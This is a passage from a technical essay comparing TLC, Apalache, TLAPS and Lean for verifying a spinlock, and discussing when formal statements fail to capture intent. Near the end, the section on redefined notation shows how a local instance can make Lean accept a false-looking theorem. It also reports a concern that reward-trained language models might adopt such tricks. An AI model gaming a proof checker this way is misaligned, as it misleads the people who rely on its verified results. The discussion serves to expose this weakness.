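                IF flag = FALSE THEN "entering" ELSE "spinning"]
           /\ flag' = flag

Take(t) == /\ pc[t] = "entering"
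           /\ flag' = TRUE
           /\ pc' = [pc EXCEPT ![t] = "locked"]
```

After the matching change to `Next`, TLC reports that `MutualExclusion` fails and prints a behaviour like this one:

| State | Action | Flag | Thread A | Thread B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (start) | free | idle | idle |
| 2 | `StartLock(A)` | free | trying | idle |
| 3 | `StartLock(B)` | free | trying | trying |
| 4 | `Look(A)` | free | entering | trying |
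| 5 | `Look(B)` | free | entering | entering |
| 6 | `Take(A)` | taken | locked | entering |
| 7 | `Take(B)` | taken | locked | locked |

No shorter behaviour ends with both threads locked, because each thread needs three steps to get there. Breadth-first search reaches all states five steps from the start before any that are six steps away, so the first violation it finds is always one of the nearest. This makes the output much easier to read, since every step in it is necessary. If several worker threads share the search, TLC no longer guarantees the shortest behaviour, because one worker may get ahead of the others.

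Tests could easily miss this error, but TLC finds it after examining at most 19 other states because it tries every order of steps, however unlikely.

TLC also finds errors in much larger designs. Yu and colleagues report that it found about two dozen errors in an 1,800-line specification that the engineers in charge of testing wrote for another multiprocessor cache protocol. Most were mistakes only in the specification, but two were also in the hardware design, which the engineers then changed. One model of the protocol had about 12 million reachable states, and TLC took seven and a half hours to check it on a workstation of the time.

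### Counting the states

The spinlock is simple enough that we can work out the number of reachable states for any number of threads, n.

If the flag is taken, exactly one thread is locked. There are n choices for that thread, and each of the others can be idle, trying or spinning, which gives n × 3^(n−1) states. All of them are reachable, because the chosen thread can take the lock first, and each of the others can then stay idle, begin trying, or check the taken flag and start spinning.

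If the flag is free, no thread is locked, which leaves 3^n combinations of the other three positions. The combination with every thread spinning is unreachable because no action ends in it. `StartLock` leaves a thread trying, `Unlock` leaves a thread idle, and after `Acquire` the flag is always taken. Every other combination is reachable, because a thread that is not spinning in that combination can first hold the lock while the others get into position. It then releases the lock and, if necessary, begins trying again.

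The total is (3^n − 1) + n × 3^(n−1), which simplifies to (n + 3) × 3^(n−1) − 1. The last column of this table is the space for the fingerprints alone, at eight bytes each:

| Threads | Reachable states | Fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 112 bytes |
| 3 | 53 | 424 bytes |
| 10 | 255,878 | 2 megabytes |
| 20 | 26,732,013,740 | 214 gigabytes |
| 30 | about 2.3 × 10^15 | 18 petabytes |

Each additional thread more than triples the number of states. This growth, called state explosion, is the main limit on model checking. The spinlock has only one shared bit and four positions per thread, so the problem is worse in most real designs.

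In *Specification and Verification With the TLA+ Trifecta*, Konnov, Kuppe and Merz (2022) checked a specification for detecting when a distributed computation has finished. Each node is active or inactive and can have any number of undelivered messages, so the state space is infinite even for a fixed number of nodes. Konnov and colleagues therefore restricted TLC to states with at most three undelivered messages per node. TLC found 4,097 states for four nodes and 262,145 for six. Under this restriction, each node has eight possible states (active or inactive, with zero to three messages), which gives 8^4 = 4,096 combinations for four nodes and 8^6 = 262,144 for six. The one additional state in each case is that in which the computation has finished and the system has detected it.

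TLC has an option that raises this limit by counting equivalent states as one. The spinlock treats all threads alike, so a state in which A is locked and B is trying is equivalent to one with the names exchanged. Counting such states as one would reduce the total for n threads to (n + 1)² − 1, or 440 for twenty threads. But TLC recognises equivalent states by trying every permutation of the threads, and twenty threads have about 2.4 × 10^18 permutations, so in practice the option helps only with small numbers of threads.

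Apalache turns all behaviours up to a certain length into one logical problem for the solver Z3, which avoids listing states. In the termination example, it needed no limit on the number of messages. It took less than a minute for four nodes and up to ten steps, but Konnov and colleagues found that it slowed down considerably with more nodes or longer behaviours. TLC can also generate behaviours at random instead of searching exhaustively. This works for specifications of any size but doesn't guarantee that every reachable state is checked.

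### Fairness and starvation

In TLA+, the liveness property that every thread trying to get the lock eventually does is

```tla
NoStarvation == \A t \in Threads :
                  (pc[t] = "trying") ~> (pc[t] = "locked")
```

where `\A` means "for all" and `P ~> Q` means that whenever P is true, Q is true then or later. `Spec` does not imply `NoStarvation` without added fairness conditions.

An action is enabled in a state if the state has a successor that the action allows. TLA+ has two standard fairness conditions. Weak fairness of an action means that if the action is enabled continuously from some point on, it happens infinitely often. Strong fairness means that if it is enabled infinitely often, perhaps with interruptions, it happens infinitely often. With `<>` for "eventually", the definitions are:

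```tla
WF_v(A) == <>[](ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
SF_v(A) == []<>(ENABLED <<A>>_v) => []<><<A>>_v
```

The only difference is between `<>[]` ("eventually always") and `[]<>` ("always eventually"). `<<A>>_v` means an A step that changes v, so a stuttering step never counts.

Suppose we require weak fairness of `Acquire(t)` and `Unlock(t)` for every thread t. A thread can still starve. Let A take the lock, and let B begin trying, find the flag taken and spin. From there the following three steps can repeat forever:

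| Action | Flag | Thread A | Thread B | Can B take the lock next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `Unlock(A)` | free | idle | spinning | yes |
| `StartLock(A)` | free | trying | spinning | yes |
| `Acquire(A)` | taken | locked | spinning | no |

While B is spinning and A holds the lock, checking the flag again changes no variables, so `<<Acquire(B)>>_vars` is not enabled. It becomes enabled each time A releases the lock and disabled each time A takes it again. Because it never stays enabled forever, weak fairness does not require it to happen.

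Strong fairness of `Acquire(t)` and weak fairness of `Unlock(t)` together prevent this. Suppose B begins trying and never gets the lock. While B is trying, `Acquire(B)` is enabled whether or not the flag is free, so it must eventually happen, and after that B spins forever. If the flag is free infinitely often, `Acquire(B)` is enabled infinitely often, so by strong fairness it happens and B gets the lock. Otherwise, the flag stays taken from some point on, so some thread holds the lock and its `Unlock` action is continuously enabled. By weak fairness, that action happens and frees the flag. Both cases contradict the assumption.

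`StartLock` needs no fairness condition, because a thread should be free to stop forever while it doesn't need the lock. *Safety versus Liveness*, a tutorial on Lamport's website, makes this point about mutual exclusion in general.

The effect of these fairness conditions depends on how we write the action. If we add a variable that counts failed attempts, checking a taken flag changes the state, so `Acquire(B)` happens infinitely often if B keeps failing. This satisfies strong fairness, so B can starve again.

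Strong fairness is also a lot to assume, because the spinlock's code does nothing to favour a thread that has waited a long time. The guarantee would have to come from the hardware and the scheduler. According to *Weak and Strong Fairness*, Microsoft's thread scheduler is not strongly fair and only makes it extremely likely that every thread gets its turn. A programmer who needs certainty would do better with another lock, such as a ticket lock, in which threads take numbers and enter in order.

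TLC checks a liveness property by looking for a reachable loop of states that satisfies the fairness conditions and violates the property, such as the three steps in the table. It looks for loops because no single state can violate a liveness property, and any infinite behaviour in a finite state space must revisit some states infinitely often. When TLC finds such a loop, it prints the loop and the path to it. Lamport warns in *Specifying Systems* that this is much slower than checking invariants, but he recommends it for finding actions that are sometimes disabled by mistake. Invariants tend to miss this error because it only removes behaviours.

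### What a pass means

If TLC finds no violation of mutual exclusion with `Threads = {A, B}`, the result holds for two threads only. If the user limits the search, as Konnov and colleagues did with the number of messages, the result covers only behaviours within that limit.

For a different design, a small model can be misleading. Suppose a ticket lock stores its numbers in two bits, so they run from 0 to 3 and then restart. With up to four threads, no two waiting threads ever have the same number, and TLC finds no violation of mutual exclusion. With five, the first and last threads can both draw 0, and both enter when the lock reaches 0. With eight-bit numbers, the lock fails only with 257 or more threads, far too many for any exhaustive search.

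There is no general rule for how large a model has to be. In an example configuration file in *Specifying Systems*, Lamport sets one constant to a set of two values and adds the comment "Is this big enough?" He writes "Try 3 next" beside a queue length of 2. Most engineers similarly increase the constants until the search takes too long. Extrapolating from three threads is reasonable for the spinlock because the flag does not show a thread how many others are competing for the lock. But TLC has not checked this argument about the design, and making it rigorous for every number of threads requires a proof.

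## Proving a TLA+ design correct for any number of processes

The spinlock has 53 reachable states with three threads and 188 with four. Each of the 188 includes the position of the fourth thread, so none of them is among the 53, and TLC has examined none of them when it passes the lock with three threads.

Extrapolating can go wrong even for a lock this simple. Suppose a programmer adds a rule to relieve congestion: a spinning thread may take the lock, whatever the flag's value, if at least two other threads are also spinning. With three threads, all three would have to spin at once, which never happens, so TLC finds the same 53 states as before and no violation. With four threads, A can hold the lock while B, C and D spin, and the new rule then lets B take it too.

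### An inductive invariant for the spinlock

A proof for every number of threads works by reasoning about a single arbitrary step, since the states can't all be listed. An inductive invariant is a condition that is true at the start and stays true after every possible step from any state that satisfies it, including states the system can't reach. Such a condition is true after one step, therefore after two, and so on.

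Mutual exclusion is an invariant of the spinlock, but it is not inductive. In a state where the flag is free, A is locked and B is trying, mutual exclusion holds because only one thread is locked. But B can then find the flag free and become locked too. The real lock never reaches this state, but mutual exclusion alone does not rule it out.

The trouble with this state is that the flag is free while a thread holds the lock. A stronger condition rules that out:

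```tla
TypeOK == /\ flag \in BOOLEAN
          /\ pc \in [Threads ->
                      {"idle", "trying", "spinning", "locked"}]

Inv == /\ TypeOK
       /\ Cardinality({t \in Threads : pc[t] = "locked"})
            = IF flag THEN 1 ELSE 0
```

The second part of `Inv` means that exactly one thread is locked if the lock is taken, and none if it is free. `TypeOK` lists the values the variables may have. TLA+ has no types, so without this condition the flag could be 7. According to *TLA+ Proofs* (Cousineau, Doligez and colleagues, 2012), almost every inductive invariant in TLA+ needs a condition like `TypeOK`.

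`Inv` implies mutual exclusion, since neither 0 nor 1 is more than 1. It is true at the start, when the flag is free and every thread is idle. That leaves the steps:

| Step | Flag | Locked threads | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| `StartLock(t)` | unchanged | unchanged | t goes from idle to trying |
| `Acquire(t)`, flag free | free to taken | 0 to 1 | by `Inv`, no thread was locked before |
| `Acquire(t)`, flag taken | stays taken | stays 1 | t was not locked and ends up spinning |
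| `Unlock(t)` | taken to free | 1 to 0 | t was locked, so by `Inv` the flag was taken and no other thread was locked |
| Stuttering step | unchanged | unchanged | nothing changes |

This argument doesn't depend on the number of threads, so it works for thirty as well as for two. The programmer's congestion rule would add a row in which the flag stays taken and the number of locked threads goes from 1 to 2, and the proof would fail at that row.

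With two threads, 30 of the 32 conceivable states satisfy mutual exclusion, 15 satisfy `Inv` and 14 are reachable. The one unreachable state that satisfies `Inv` has a free flag and both threads spinning. It doesn't invalidate the proof, because every step from it leads to another state that satisfies `Inv`. There is exactly one such state for any number of threads. An inductive invariant may include unreachable states, so it can be much simpler than an exact description of the reachable ones.

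Finding the invariant is usually the hard part. *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs* (2026) describes a proof about an abstract version of Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of a log consistent on several machines. The proof's inductive invariant has 12 parts. According to the essay, several recent PhD theses dealt only with automating the search for such invariants. In practice, people guess a condition, find a step that breaks it, and strengthen the condition until no such step remains. TLC can help on small instances. As Cousineau and colleagues explain, the user puts the candidate invariant in place of `Init` and checks whether it is still an invariant. For the spinlock with two threads, TLC would then start from all 15 states that satisfy `Inv`.

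### Apalache

Konnov, Kukovec and Tran, in *TLA+ Model Checking Made Symbolic*, presented Apalache as the first symbolic model checker for TLA+. It treats a search as a problem about unknowns. To look for a violation within k steps, it makes k + 1 copies of the variables, one for each state of the behaviour, and asks the solver Z3 for values that satisfy this formula:

```
Init(0) and Next(0,1) and Next(1,2) and ... and Next(k-1,k)
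and (not P(0) or not P(1) or ... or not P(k))
```

Here `P` is the property, and the numbers show which copies of the variables each formula refers to. If Z3 finds such values, they make up a behaviour that violates `P`. If there are none, no behaviour of up to k steps (10 by default) violates `P`. The faulty lock with the split test-and-set needs six steps to put two threads in the lock, so a search limited to five steps would miss the fault.

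An inductive invariant removes the limit on length. The user runs Apalache three times, following the scheme in Apalache's *Running the Tool*:

```
apalache check --init=Init --inv=Inv --length=0 Spinlock.tla
apalache check --init=Inv --inv=Inv --length=1 Spinlock.tla
apalache check --init=Inv --inv=MutualExclusion --length=0 Spinlock.tla
```

The first run checks that `Inv` is true at the start, the second that every step from a state satisfying `Inv` leads to another state that satisfies it, and the third that `Inv` implies mutual exclusion. If the user tries the second run with `TypeOK` and mutual exclusion in place of `Inv`, Apalache returns a counterexample to induction, which is a pair of states such as the one above, where B enters a lock that A already holds. The user then has to work out whether the system can reach the first state. If it can, the design is wrong. Otherwise the invariant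 needs to exclude that state.

The number of threads is still limited. Constants must have finite values, as in TLC, though Apalache can treat a constant's value as another unknown within a given range. Apalache's *Setting up specification parameters* gives an example in which one run covers every N from 3 to 10. A run on the spinlock could similarly cover all sets of up to ten threads, but the result would not apply to eleven.

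Apalache also requires a maximum size for data structures, but not for the integers inside them, as Konnov notes in slides on inductive invariants. So the termination-detection example needed no limit on undelivered messages, but Apalache still requires the number of counters, and therefore the number of nodes, to be specified.

This can make a big difference on designs larger than the spinlock. Bondarev, Ziborov and Yanovich (2026), in *Systematization of Knowledge*, surveyed more than 20 verified consensus protocols, which let several machines agree on a value or a sequence of values. For one part of the Tendermint blockchain protocol, Apalache found errors in ten minutes, while TLC did not finish. For the TetraBFT protocol, TLC could not handle even four nodes, three proposed values and five rounds of voting. The researchers instead proved safety with Apalache and an inductive invariant.

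Apalache is usually better at finding violations than at showing that there are none. Igor Konnov gave a reason in the 2021 mailing list thread *Inductive Invariants and Counterexamples in TLAPS*. Apalache expands a statement about all threads into one statement per thread. A solver can quickly search these for a bad case, but it can no longer use the general statement to rule out all cases at once.

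### TLAPS

TLAPS, the TLA+ Proof System, does not need a value for `Threads`. It is enough to assume that the set is finite, so that `Cardinality` makes sense. The user writes a proof as a tree of claims. Here is an outline for the spinlock, with most of the lowest-level proofs left out:

```tla
THEOREM Spec => []MutualExclusion
<1>1. Init => Inv
<1>2. Inv /\ [Next]_vars => Inv'
  <2>1. ASSUME Inv, NEW t \in Threads, StartLock(t) PROVE Inv'
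  <2>2. ASSUME Inv, NEW t \in Threads, Acquire(t)   PROVE Inv'
  <2>3. ASSUME Inv, NEW t \in Threads, Unlock(t)    PROVE Inv'
  <2>4. ASSUME Inv, vars' = vars                    PROVE Inv'
  <2>5. QED BY <2>1, <2>2, <2>3, <2>4 DEF Next
<1>3. Inv => MutualExclusion
<1>4. QED BY <1>1, <1>2, <1>3, PTL DEF Spec
```

The number in angle brackets is a claim's level in the tree, and `QED` stands for the goal of the level above. `Inv'` is `Inv` with a prime on every variable, so it describes the state after the step. Claims `<2>1` to `<2>4` correspond to the rows of the table above, except that one claim covers both cases of `Acquire`. The last line extends the result from single steps to whole behaviours, which requires temporal logic. TLAPS could not yet handle temporal logic when Cousineau and colleagues wrote their paper, but it now has a backend for such proof steps, which `PTL` selects.

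A claim that isn't broken into smaller steps needs a leaf proof, which only names the facts and definitions to use. The leaf proof for `<1>1` would name the definitions of `Init`, `Inv` and `TypeOK` and the fact that an empty set has no elements. TLAPS expands only the definitions the user names, because expanding all of them often produces formulas too large for the provers. Forgetting to name a needed definition is a common mistake.

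A program called the proof manager reads the tree and tracks what the user may assume at each point. It turns each leaf into one or more proof obligations, which are self-contained claims that a conclusion follows from certain facts. By default, it sends each obligation to Z3, then to the first-order logic prover Zenon, and then to the proof assistant Isabelle, stopping when one succeeds (TLAPS's *Advanced options*). Z3 gets five seconds unless the user allows more.

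If all three fail, the user splits the claim into smaller ones. Cousineau and colleagues show this with Peterson's algorithm, a lock for two processes. They first tried to prove the counterpart of `<1>2` in one go. Zenon and Isabelle, the default provers at the time, both failed on the resulting 65-line obligation, but an SMT solver proved it in a few seconds. They then wrote a longer proof for Zenon and Isabelle alone, with a separate case for when the process that moves is the one the claim is about. The documentation page *Tactics* advises users to add proof levels like this instead of adapting a proof to one prover, since provers change and simple obligations are likely to remain provable when they do.

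In Lean, by contrast, tactics usually transform a goal until nothing is left to prove. Zhou and Tripakis (2025), in *Towards Language Model Guided TLA+ Proof Automation*, prove in both systems that x + x is even. Their Lean proof is a list of commands, and a reader has to run it to see the goal after each one. The TLA+ proof states the intermediate claims and leaves the provers to prove them. According to *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search*, this makes TLA+ proofs much easier to read than Lean's but harder to write, because it is often unclear why a proof fails. An obligation can fail because it is false, because the user forgot a definition, or because it is too hard for the provers. In each case, TLAPS displays the obligation but no counterexample.

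It therefore makes sense to run a model checker first. Cousineau and colleagues strongly recommend this, including for mathematical facts that a proof assumes without proving, because these are easy to get wrong when written formally.

Larger designs take a lot of work to prove. In *Towards Autonomous Protocol Proofs*, the 12 parts of the Raft invariant produced 2,559 proof obligations, and the file grew from 296 lines to about 1,720. The essay estimates that such a proof used to take a very capable master's or PhD student months, but a language model wrote this one in no more than about 40 minutes per part. Even so, its author is not very interested in full proofs for practical engineering. He finds checking a sufficiently large finite model is often a better use of effort, because it is easier to automate and to repeat after a change.

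### The logic of TLA inside Lean

Lean has no built-in notion of a state or a behaviour, but a few definitions supply them:

```lean
inductive Position where
  | idle | trying | spinning | locked

structure State (Thread : Type) where
  flag : Bool
  pc   : Thread → Position

def Unlock {Thread : Type} (t : Thread)
    (s s' : State Thread) : Prop :=
  s.pc t = .locked ∧ s'.flag = false ∧
  s'.pc t = .idle ∧ ∀ u, u ≠ t → s'.pc u = s.pc u

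def Always {S : Type} (P : S → Prop) (b : Nat → S) : Prop :=
  ∀ n, P (b n)
```

`Unlock` is a statement about two states, like the action in TLA+, with `s'` for the state after the step. A behaviour `b` is a function that takes a number n and returns the nth state, and `Always P b` means that P is true in every state of `b`. `Thread` can be any type, so a theorem about this lock covers every number of threads, just as the theorem about `isort` covers every list. The proof goes through the same cases as before. We can state mutual exclusion as "if t and u are both locked, then t = u". Then we don't need to count anything, and the theorem holds even for infinitely many threads.

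*Leslie*, a library for Lean 4, provides such definitions for all of TLA's logic and proved rules for using them. One rule derives an invariant from proofs that it holds initially and that every step preserves it. Another derives liveness properties from weak fairness. The library has a finished proof about a ticket lock. Its proof about Paxos, a consensus protocol, still has two gaps marked with `sorry`, which Lean accepts with a warning in place of a missing proof.

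Veil, another tool built inside Lean, automates much of the laborious work of writing everything out in Lean. *Lessons from Building an Auto-Active Verifier in Lean* (Pîrlea, Gladshtein and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates it on a protocol in which machines arranged in a ring elect a leader. The user declares a type of machines without fixing how many there are, writes the actions in a small special-purpose language, and adds three conditions to the property that there is at most one leader. A single command then runs a solver to check whether every action preserves every condition. If a check fails, Veil displays a counterexample to induction. If the solver cannot settle a check, the user can prove the claim with ordinary Lean tactics. Veil can also search a finite instance from the same file, as TLC does. It is rather slow, though, taking 160 seconds on its largest case study, compared with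 50 seconds for Ivy, an older tool of the same kind.

### When a finite check is enough

Some designs have a cutoff, a number K such that if a property holds for every number of processes up to K, it holds for any number. Someone has to prove the cutoff once for a whole class of designs. A finite search can then determine whether the property holds for each design in the class.

*Leslie* contains such a theorem for protocols that work in rounds of voting, treat all processes alike and act when the share of matching votes exceeds a threshold. Messages must also count only in the round in which processes sent them. If the threshold is the fraction a/d and each process has k possible states, then

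K = ⌈k × d / (d − a)⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For a threshold of two thirds, this is 3k + 1, so 13 processes suffice if each has four possible states. The idea is that only the share of processes in each state matters. A violation with a thousand processes can then be scaled down to one with K, provided that K is large enough for rounding not to push any share across the threshold.

Bondarev and colleagues describe a related technique, threshold automata, which counts how many processes are at each position in the protocol without tracking which ones. Researchers used it to verify both safety and liveness of the Red Belly blockchain's consensus protocol for any number of nodes, provided that fewer than a third are faulty. The technique suits regular, symmetric protocols but is much less natural for newer designs in which the set of participants changes over time.

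No method can find a cutoff for every design. A row of n threads can simulate a computer with n cells of memory, so one could build a lock that fails only if the simulated program stops. With a correct cutoff K for this lock, we could find out whether the program ever stops by checking all sizes up to K, but Turing proved that no method can determine this for every program. *Leslie* does not cover the spinlock, because the spinlock's threads compete for a flag instead of voting in rounds. Its inductive invariant is so simple that a cutoff would save little work anyway.

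### The argument about expressiveness

In the mailing list thread that Petar started in 2020, Merz thought both languages highly expressive in practice. Pressler agreed about data but argued that TLA+ is more expressive about computations. His example was "parallel or", an operation that runs two computations and returns true as soon as one of them does, even if the other never ends. No function can do this in the lambda calculus, the theory of functions on which languages like Lean build, because the function has to evaluate one of its arguments first and may wait forever. A TLA+ specification can let the two computations take turns.

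This is correct for computations written as functions, but Lean's logic can also describe a computation as a relation between states, as the definition of `Unlock` does. *Leslie* is the kind of embedding that Pressler thought possible. He also thought the formal differences mattered much less than what each language is for. In his view, Lean was made mainly for research, with great freedom to define new logics and notation, and TLA+ for engineers who want to describe large systems without becoming experts in logic.

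The later tools give some support to both sides. Pîrlea and colleagues built Veil, a separate language inside Lean, to make protocols convenient to describe, which fits Pressler's view that plain Lean is a poor starting point for an engineer. But they also built it partly out of frustration with TLA+, where they find Apalache and TLAPS less user-friendly than TLC. Andrew Helwer, who works on TLA+ tools, described the typical TLA+ proof in *TLA+ for testing computational algorithms rather than verify mathematical proofs* (2024) as "shallow but broad", meaning a great many very simple statements. The five rows of the spinlock's table are statements of this kind, and both languages can express them easily.

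### The four tools on the same lock

| | TLC | Apalache | TLAPS | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads covered | each number tried, perhaps up to ten or so | any number up to a fixed maximum | any finite number | any number |
| Length of behaviours | unlimited | up to k steps, or unlimited with `Inv` | unlimited | unlimited |
| What the user writes | the specification and a short configuration file | the same, with type annotations, and `Inv` for unlimited length | the specification, `Inv` and a tree of claims | definitions of states and steps, `Inv` and a proof |
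| What the user gets on failure | a shortest failing behaviour | a failing behaviour or a counterexample to induction | an obligation that no prover could prove | the goal that remains, or a counterexample to induction in Veil |
| Good for asking | Does this new design have an error? Can a thread starve? | Is this invariant inductive? Does the design work with unbounded counters? | Is this settled design safe at every size? | Does this protocol work at every size, and does its proof fit together with other theorems or with verified functions? |

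The table covers mutual exclusion. For checking freedom from starvation, which is a liveness property, TLC is much the easiest choice because the user only adds the fairness conditions and the property. Apalache's support for liveness is experimental, according to TLA+'s *Apalache Symbolic Model Checker*, and Veil had no built-in support as of March 2026. Liveness can be proved in TLAPS and with *Leslie*, but this takes more work than proving invariants. Only about 30% of the works that Bondarev and colleagues surveyed deal with liveness.

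For a design that is still changing, checking two or three threads with TLC gives the most information for the least work, and the check can be rerun after every edit. Bondarev and colleagues warn that even a small change to a protocol can require extensive changes to its proof. TLAPS reduces the rechecking by storing which obligations it has already proved and checking only those that an edit affects. A proof is most worthwhile for a design that has settled down, that will run at sizes no search can reach, and whose failure would be expensive. The spinlock reaches such sizes on any machine with a few dozen threads, and its proof is short enough that the effort is hardly an objection. The proof covers only the TLA+ or Lean description, so the Rust code in Asterinas needs a separate argument.

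## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof that covers every number of threads can still establish a different property from the one the author intended. Lean and the TLA+ tools can't detect this because the author's intention isn't part of their input.

Often the wrong statement is simply too weak. If the author of the sorting specification `Correct` had forgotten to require a permutation of the input, Lean would accept this program as correct:

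```lean
def emptySort (_ : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem emptySort_ordered : ∀ xs, Ordered (emptySort xs) :=
  fun _ => List.Pairwise.nil
```

A program can meet a specification that requires only ordered output and still throw away all the user's data. Requiring the output to be the same length as the input wouldn't help much, because a list of zeros is also ordered.

A compression program has a similar problem. The obvious theorem to prove is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original:

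```lean
def compress   (x : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := x
def decompress (y : List UInt8) : List UInt8 := y

theorem roundTrip (x : List UInt8) :
    decompress (compress x) = x := rfl
```

A compressor that returns its input unchanged satisfies the theorem that `decompress (compress x) = x` for every file `x`. The theorem is useful because losing data is the worst thing a compressor can do, but it doesn't require files to get smaller. We can't fix this by requiring the output to always be shorter than the input. There are 256^n files of n bytes and fewer files of all shorter lengths combined, so two files would have to share an output, and `decompress` could restore only one of them. People want typical files to get smaller, and which files are typical depends on what people store. A programmer can prove that the output follows a published format and never exceeds the input by more than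 a few bytes, but has to measure the compression ratio on sample files.

A specification is adequate if it allows exactly the programs its author would accept. Neither Lean nor TLC can check this, because only the author knows which programs those are.

### Vacuous properties

A vacuous property holds only because it demands nothing of the system. Suppose a programmer wants to check that a thread waits for the spinlock only while the lock is taken, and adds this invariant to the TLA+ specification:

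```tla
WaitOnlyIfTaken ==
  \A t \in Threads : pc[t] = "waiting" => flag = TRUE
```

With two threads, TLC checks the property in all 14 reachable states and finds no violation. But the programmer misremembered a name. The specification calls the position "spinning", so no thread is ever "waiting", and an implication with a false condition is true. With the right name, TLC reports a violation after five steps: both threads begin trying, A takes the lock, B finds it taken and spins, and A releases it. B is now spinning while the flag is free, which the programmer believed could not happen.

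TLA+ treats "waiting" as just another string, but Lean would reject it as unknown because the Lean version of the lock has a type for the positions. Lean theorems can still be vacuous, though. This happens when no input meets a theorem's assumptions, for example when it assumes n < 0 for a natural number n.

A mistake in the system's description can make a sensible property vacuous. If the programmer mistypes "trying" in the first line of `Acquire`, threads begin trying but never take the lock, so mutual exclusion holds trivially. TLC would report a deadlock here once both threads are trying, but not if the lock were part of a larger specification in which something else could always happen. The number of states is also a clue, since two threads now reach only 4 states instead of 14.

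### Statements that differ from the theorem in the text

Mathematicians have met the same problem on a large scale since language models began to write Lean proofs for them. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, gives an example that is essentially this:

```lean
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
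```

Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive integers. If a Lean definition states it for all of `ℕ`, which includes zero, the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the definition because it checks only that the statement is well typed.

If Lean's logic and kernel are sound, nobody can prove this version, so a finished proof rules out errors of this kind, but not errors that make a statement too easy to prove. If the author had written "there exist x, y and z" instead of "for all x, y and z", the statement would be trivially true, because x, y and z could all be 1, and 1 + 1 ≠ 1.

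A correctly proved theorem can also differ from the one in the text. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the roughly 290 results with code, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Buzzard calls an impressive achievement. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader could easily assume so from a phrase like "comes with Lean code".

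OpenAI's work on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, posted in December 2026, has a milder version of the same gap. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), the Lean proof covers one counterexample, while the six accompanying papers also state that infinitely many exist. One counterexample is enough to refute the conjecture, but the stronger result depends on the papers.

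Even a reader who knows which theorem to look at may be unable to check its statement quickly. The company Axiom Math proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, and the statement of the theorem is only a few lines long. The file that contains it imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated code. Buzzard estimates that about 5,600 of these affect the meaning of the statement, because they define the groups listed in the classification. He has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

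He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. The proof is good evidence that no group was left out by mistake. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on the list, so if a faulty definition had replaced a sporadic group with something else, the real group would be missing and the theorem would be false. The proof would not reveal a definition that accidentally included too many groups, because such a definition would make the theorem easier to prove.

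Software specifications are usually shorter than this, but they can also get long. For example, a theorem that a compiler preserves the meaning of programs depends on definitions of the source and target languages, which can run to thousands of lines.

### Redefined notation

In Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, a discussion on the Lean community's forum, the opening message contains a trick much like this one:

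```lean
local instance : Add Nat := ⟨Nat.mul⟩

theorem strange : 1 + 0 = 0 := rfl
```

Lean accepts the theorem. To interpret `+` in `1 + 0`, the elaborator looks for an instance, a declaration that defines addition for the type in question. The first line declares a new instance that defines addition of natural numbers as multiplication, and Lean uses it because it is the most recent. The kernel therefore checks 1 × 0 = 0, which is true.

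Rute points out that this is not a fault in the kernel, but the official tools didn't catch it. The build and a separate recheck of the compiled proof both succeeded, and the list of axioms was clean. Commands that display the theorem still printed `1 + 0 = 0`. Lean can also display which instance each symbol uses, but few people read statements in that form.

The same trick works on the sorting specification. Suppose this line comes before the definition of `Ordered`:

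```lean
local instance : LE Nat := ⟨fun _ _ => True⟩
```

Now `x ≤ y` is true for all numbers, so every list is ordered and a function that returns its input unchanged satisfies `Correct`, even though the text of `Correct` is the same as before.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny tested a set of small files on Lean 4.34.1, most of them apparent proofs that 2 + 2 = 5. Three used misleading definitions or types, and all three passed every kernel check, including a check by a separately written kernel. More checkers wouldn't help, because the theorems are true as formally stated. To find the problem, someone has to read each statement together with the definitions it uses.

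An honest programmer is unlikely to redefine addition by accident. Rute was concerned about language models that learn by trial and error and get a reward whenever Lean accepts a proof. Such a model could come across a trick like this and keep using it without any intention to deceive.

### Can translation from prose be guaranteed?

Specifications usually start out as prose, so someone has to translate them. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that no AI system can guarantee a faithful translation of mathematical text into Lean. They support this with a theorem and examples, which are largely independent of each other.

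Bastounis and colleagues prove a theorem about definitions that may not define anything. For example, a textbook might give a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and define m as the smallest n for which the equation p(n, x₁, …, x₉) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. It might then set r = 1/(m + 1) and remark that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every n, then m doesn't exist, and neither does r. The theorem is that no algorithm can determine for every such polynomial whether m exists, not even one that could look up whether any given program stops.

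This is hard even for a single n. A search will find a solution if there is one, but if there is none, the search never ends. Deciding whether n has no solution is therefore as hard as Turing's halting problem. Finding out whether any such n exists requires a second unlimited search on top of the first. Definitions with more layers of "for all" and "there exists" are harder still, and there is no limit to how hard they can get. So no translator can respond to every text with either a faithful translation or a correct refusal.

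The paper's informal summary of its theorem is that faithful translation is harder than any computational problem. The theorem is correct, but it has less practical force than this suggests. It rules out a guarantee for all possible texts, just as Turing's result rules out a program that can verify all other programs, and people still verify programs. It applies equally to a human translator who follows a fixed method. A translator can avoid the question of whether m exists by making its existence an explicit assumption of the Lean theorem. The Lean theorem is then weaker than the prose, but a reader can see exactly how. The paper's theorem also doesn't show how often translators make mistakes on the texts that people actually write.

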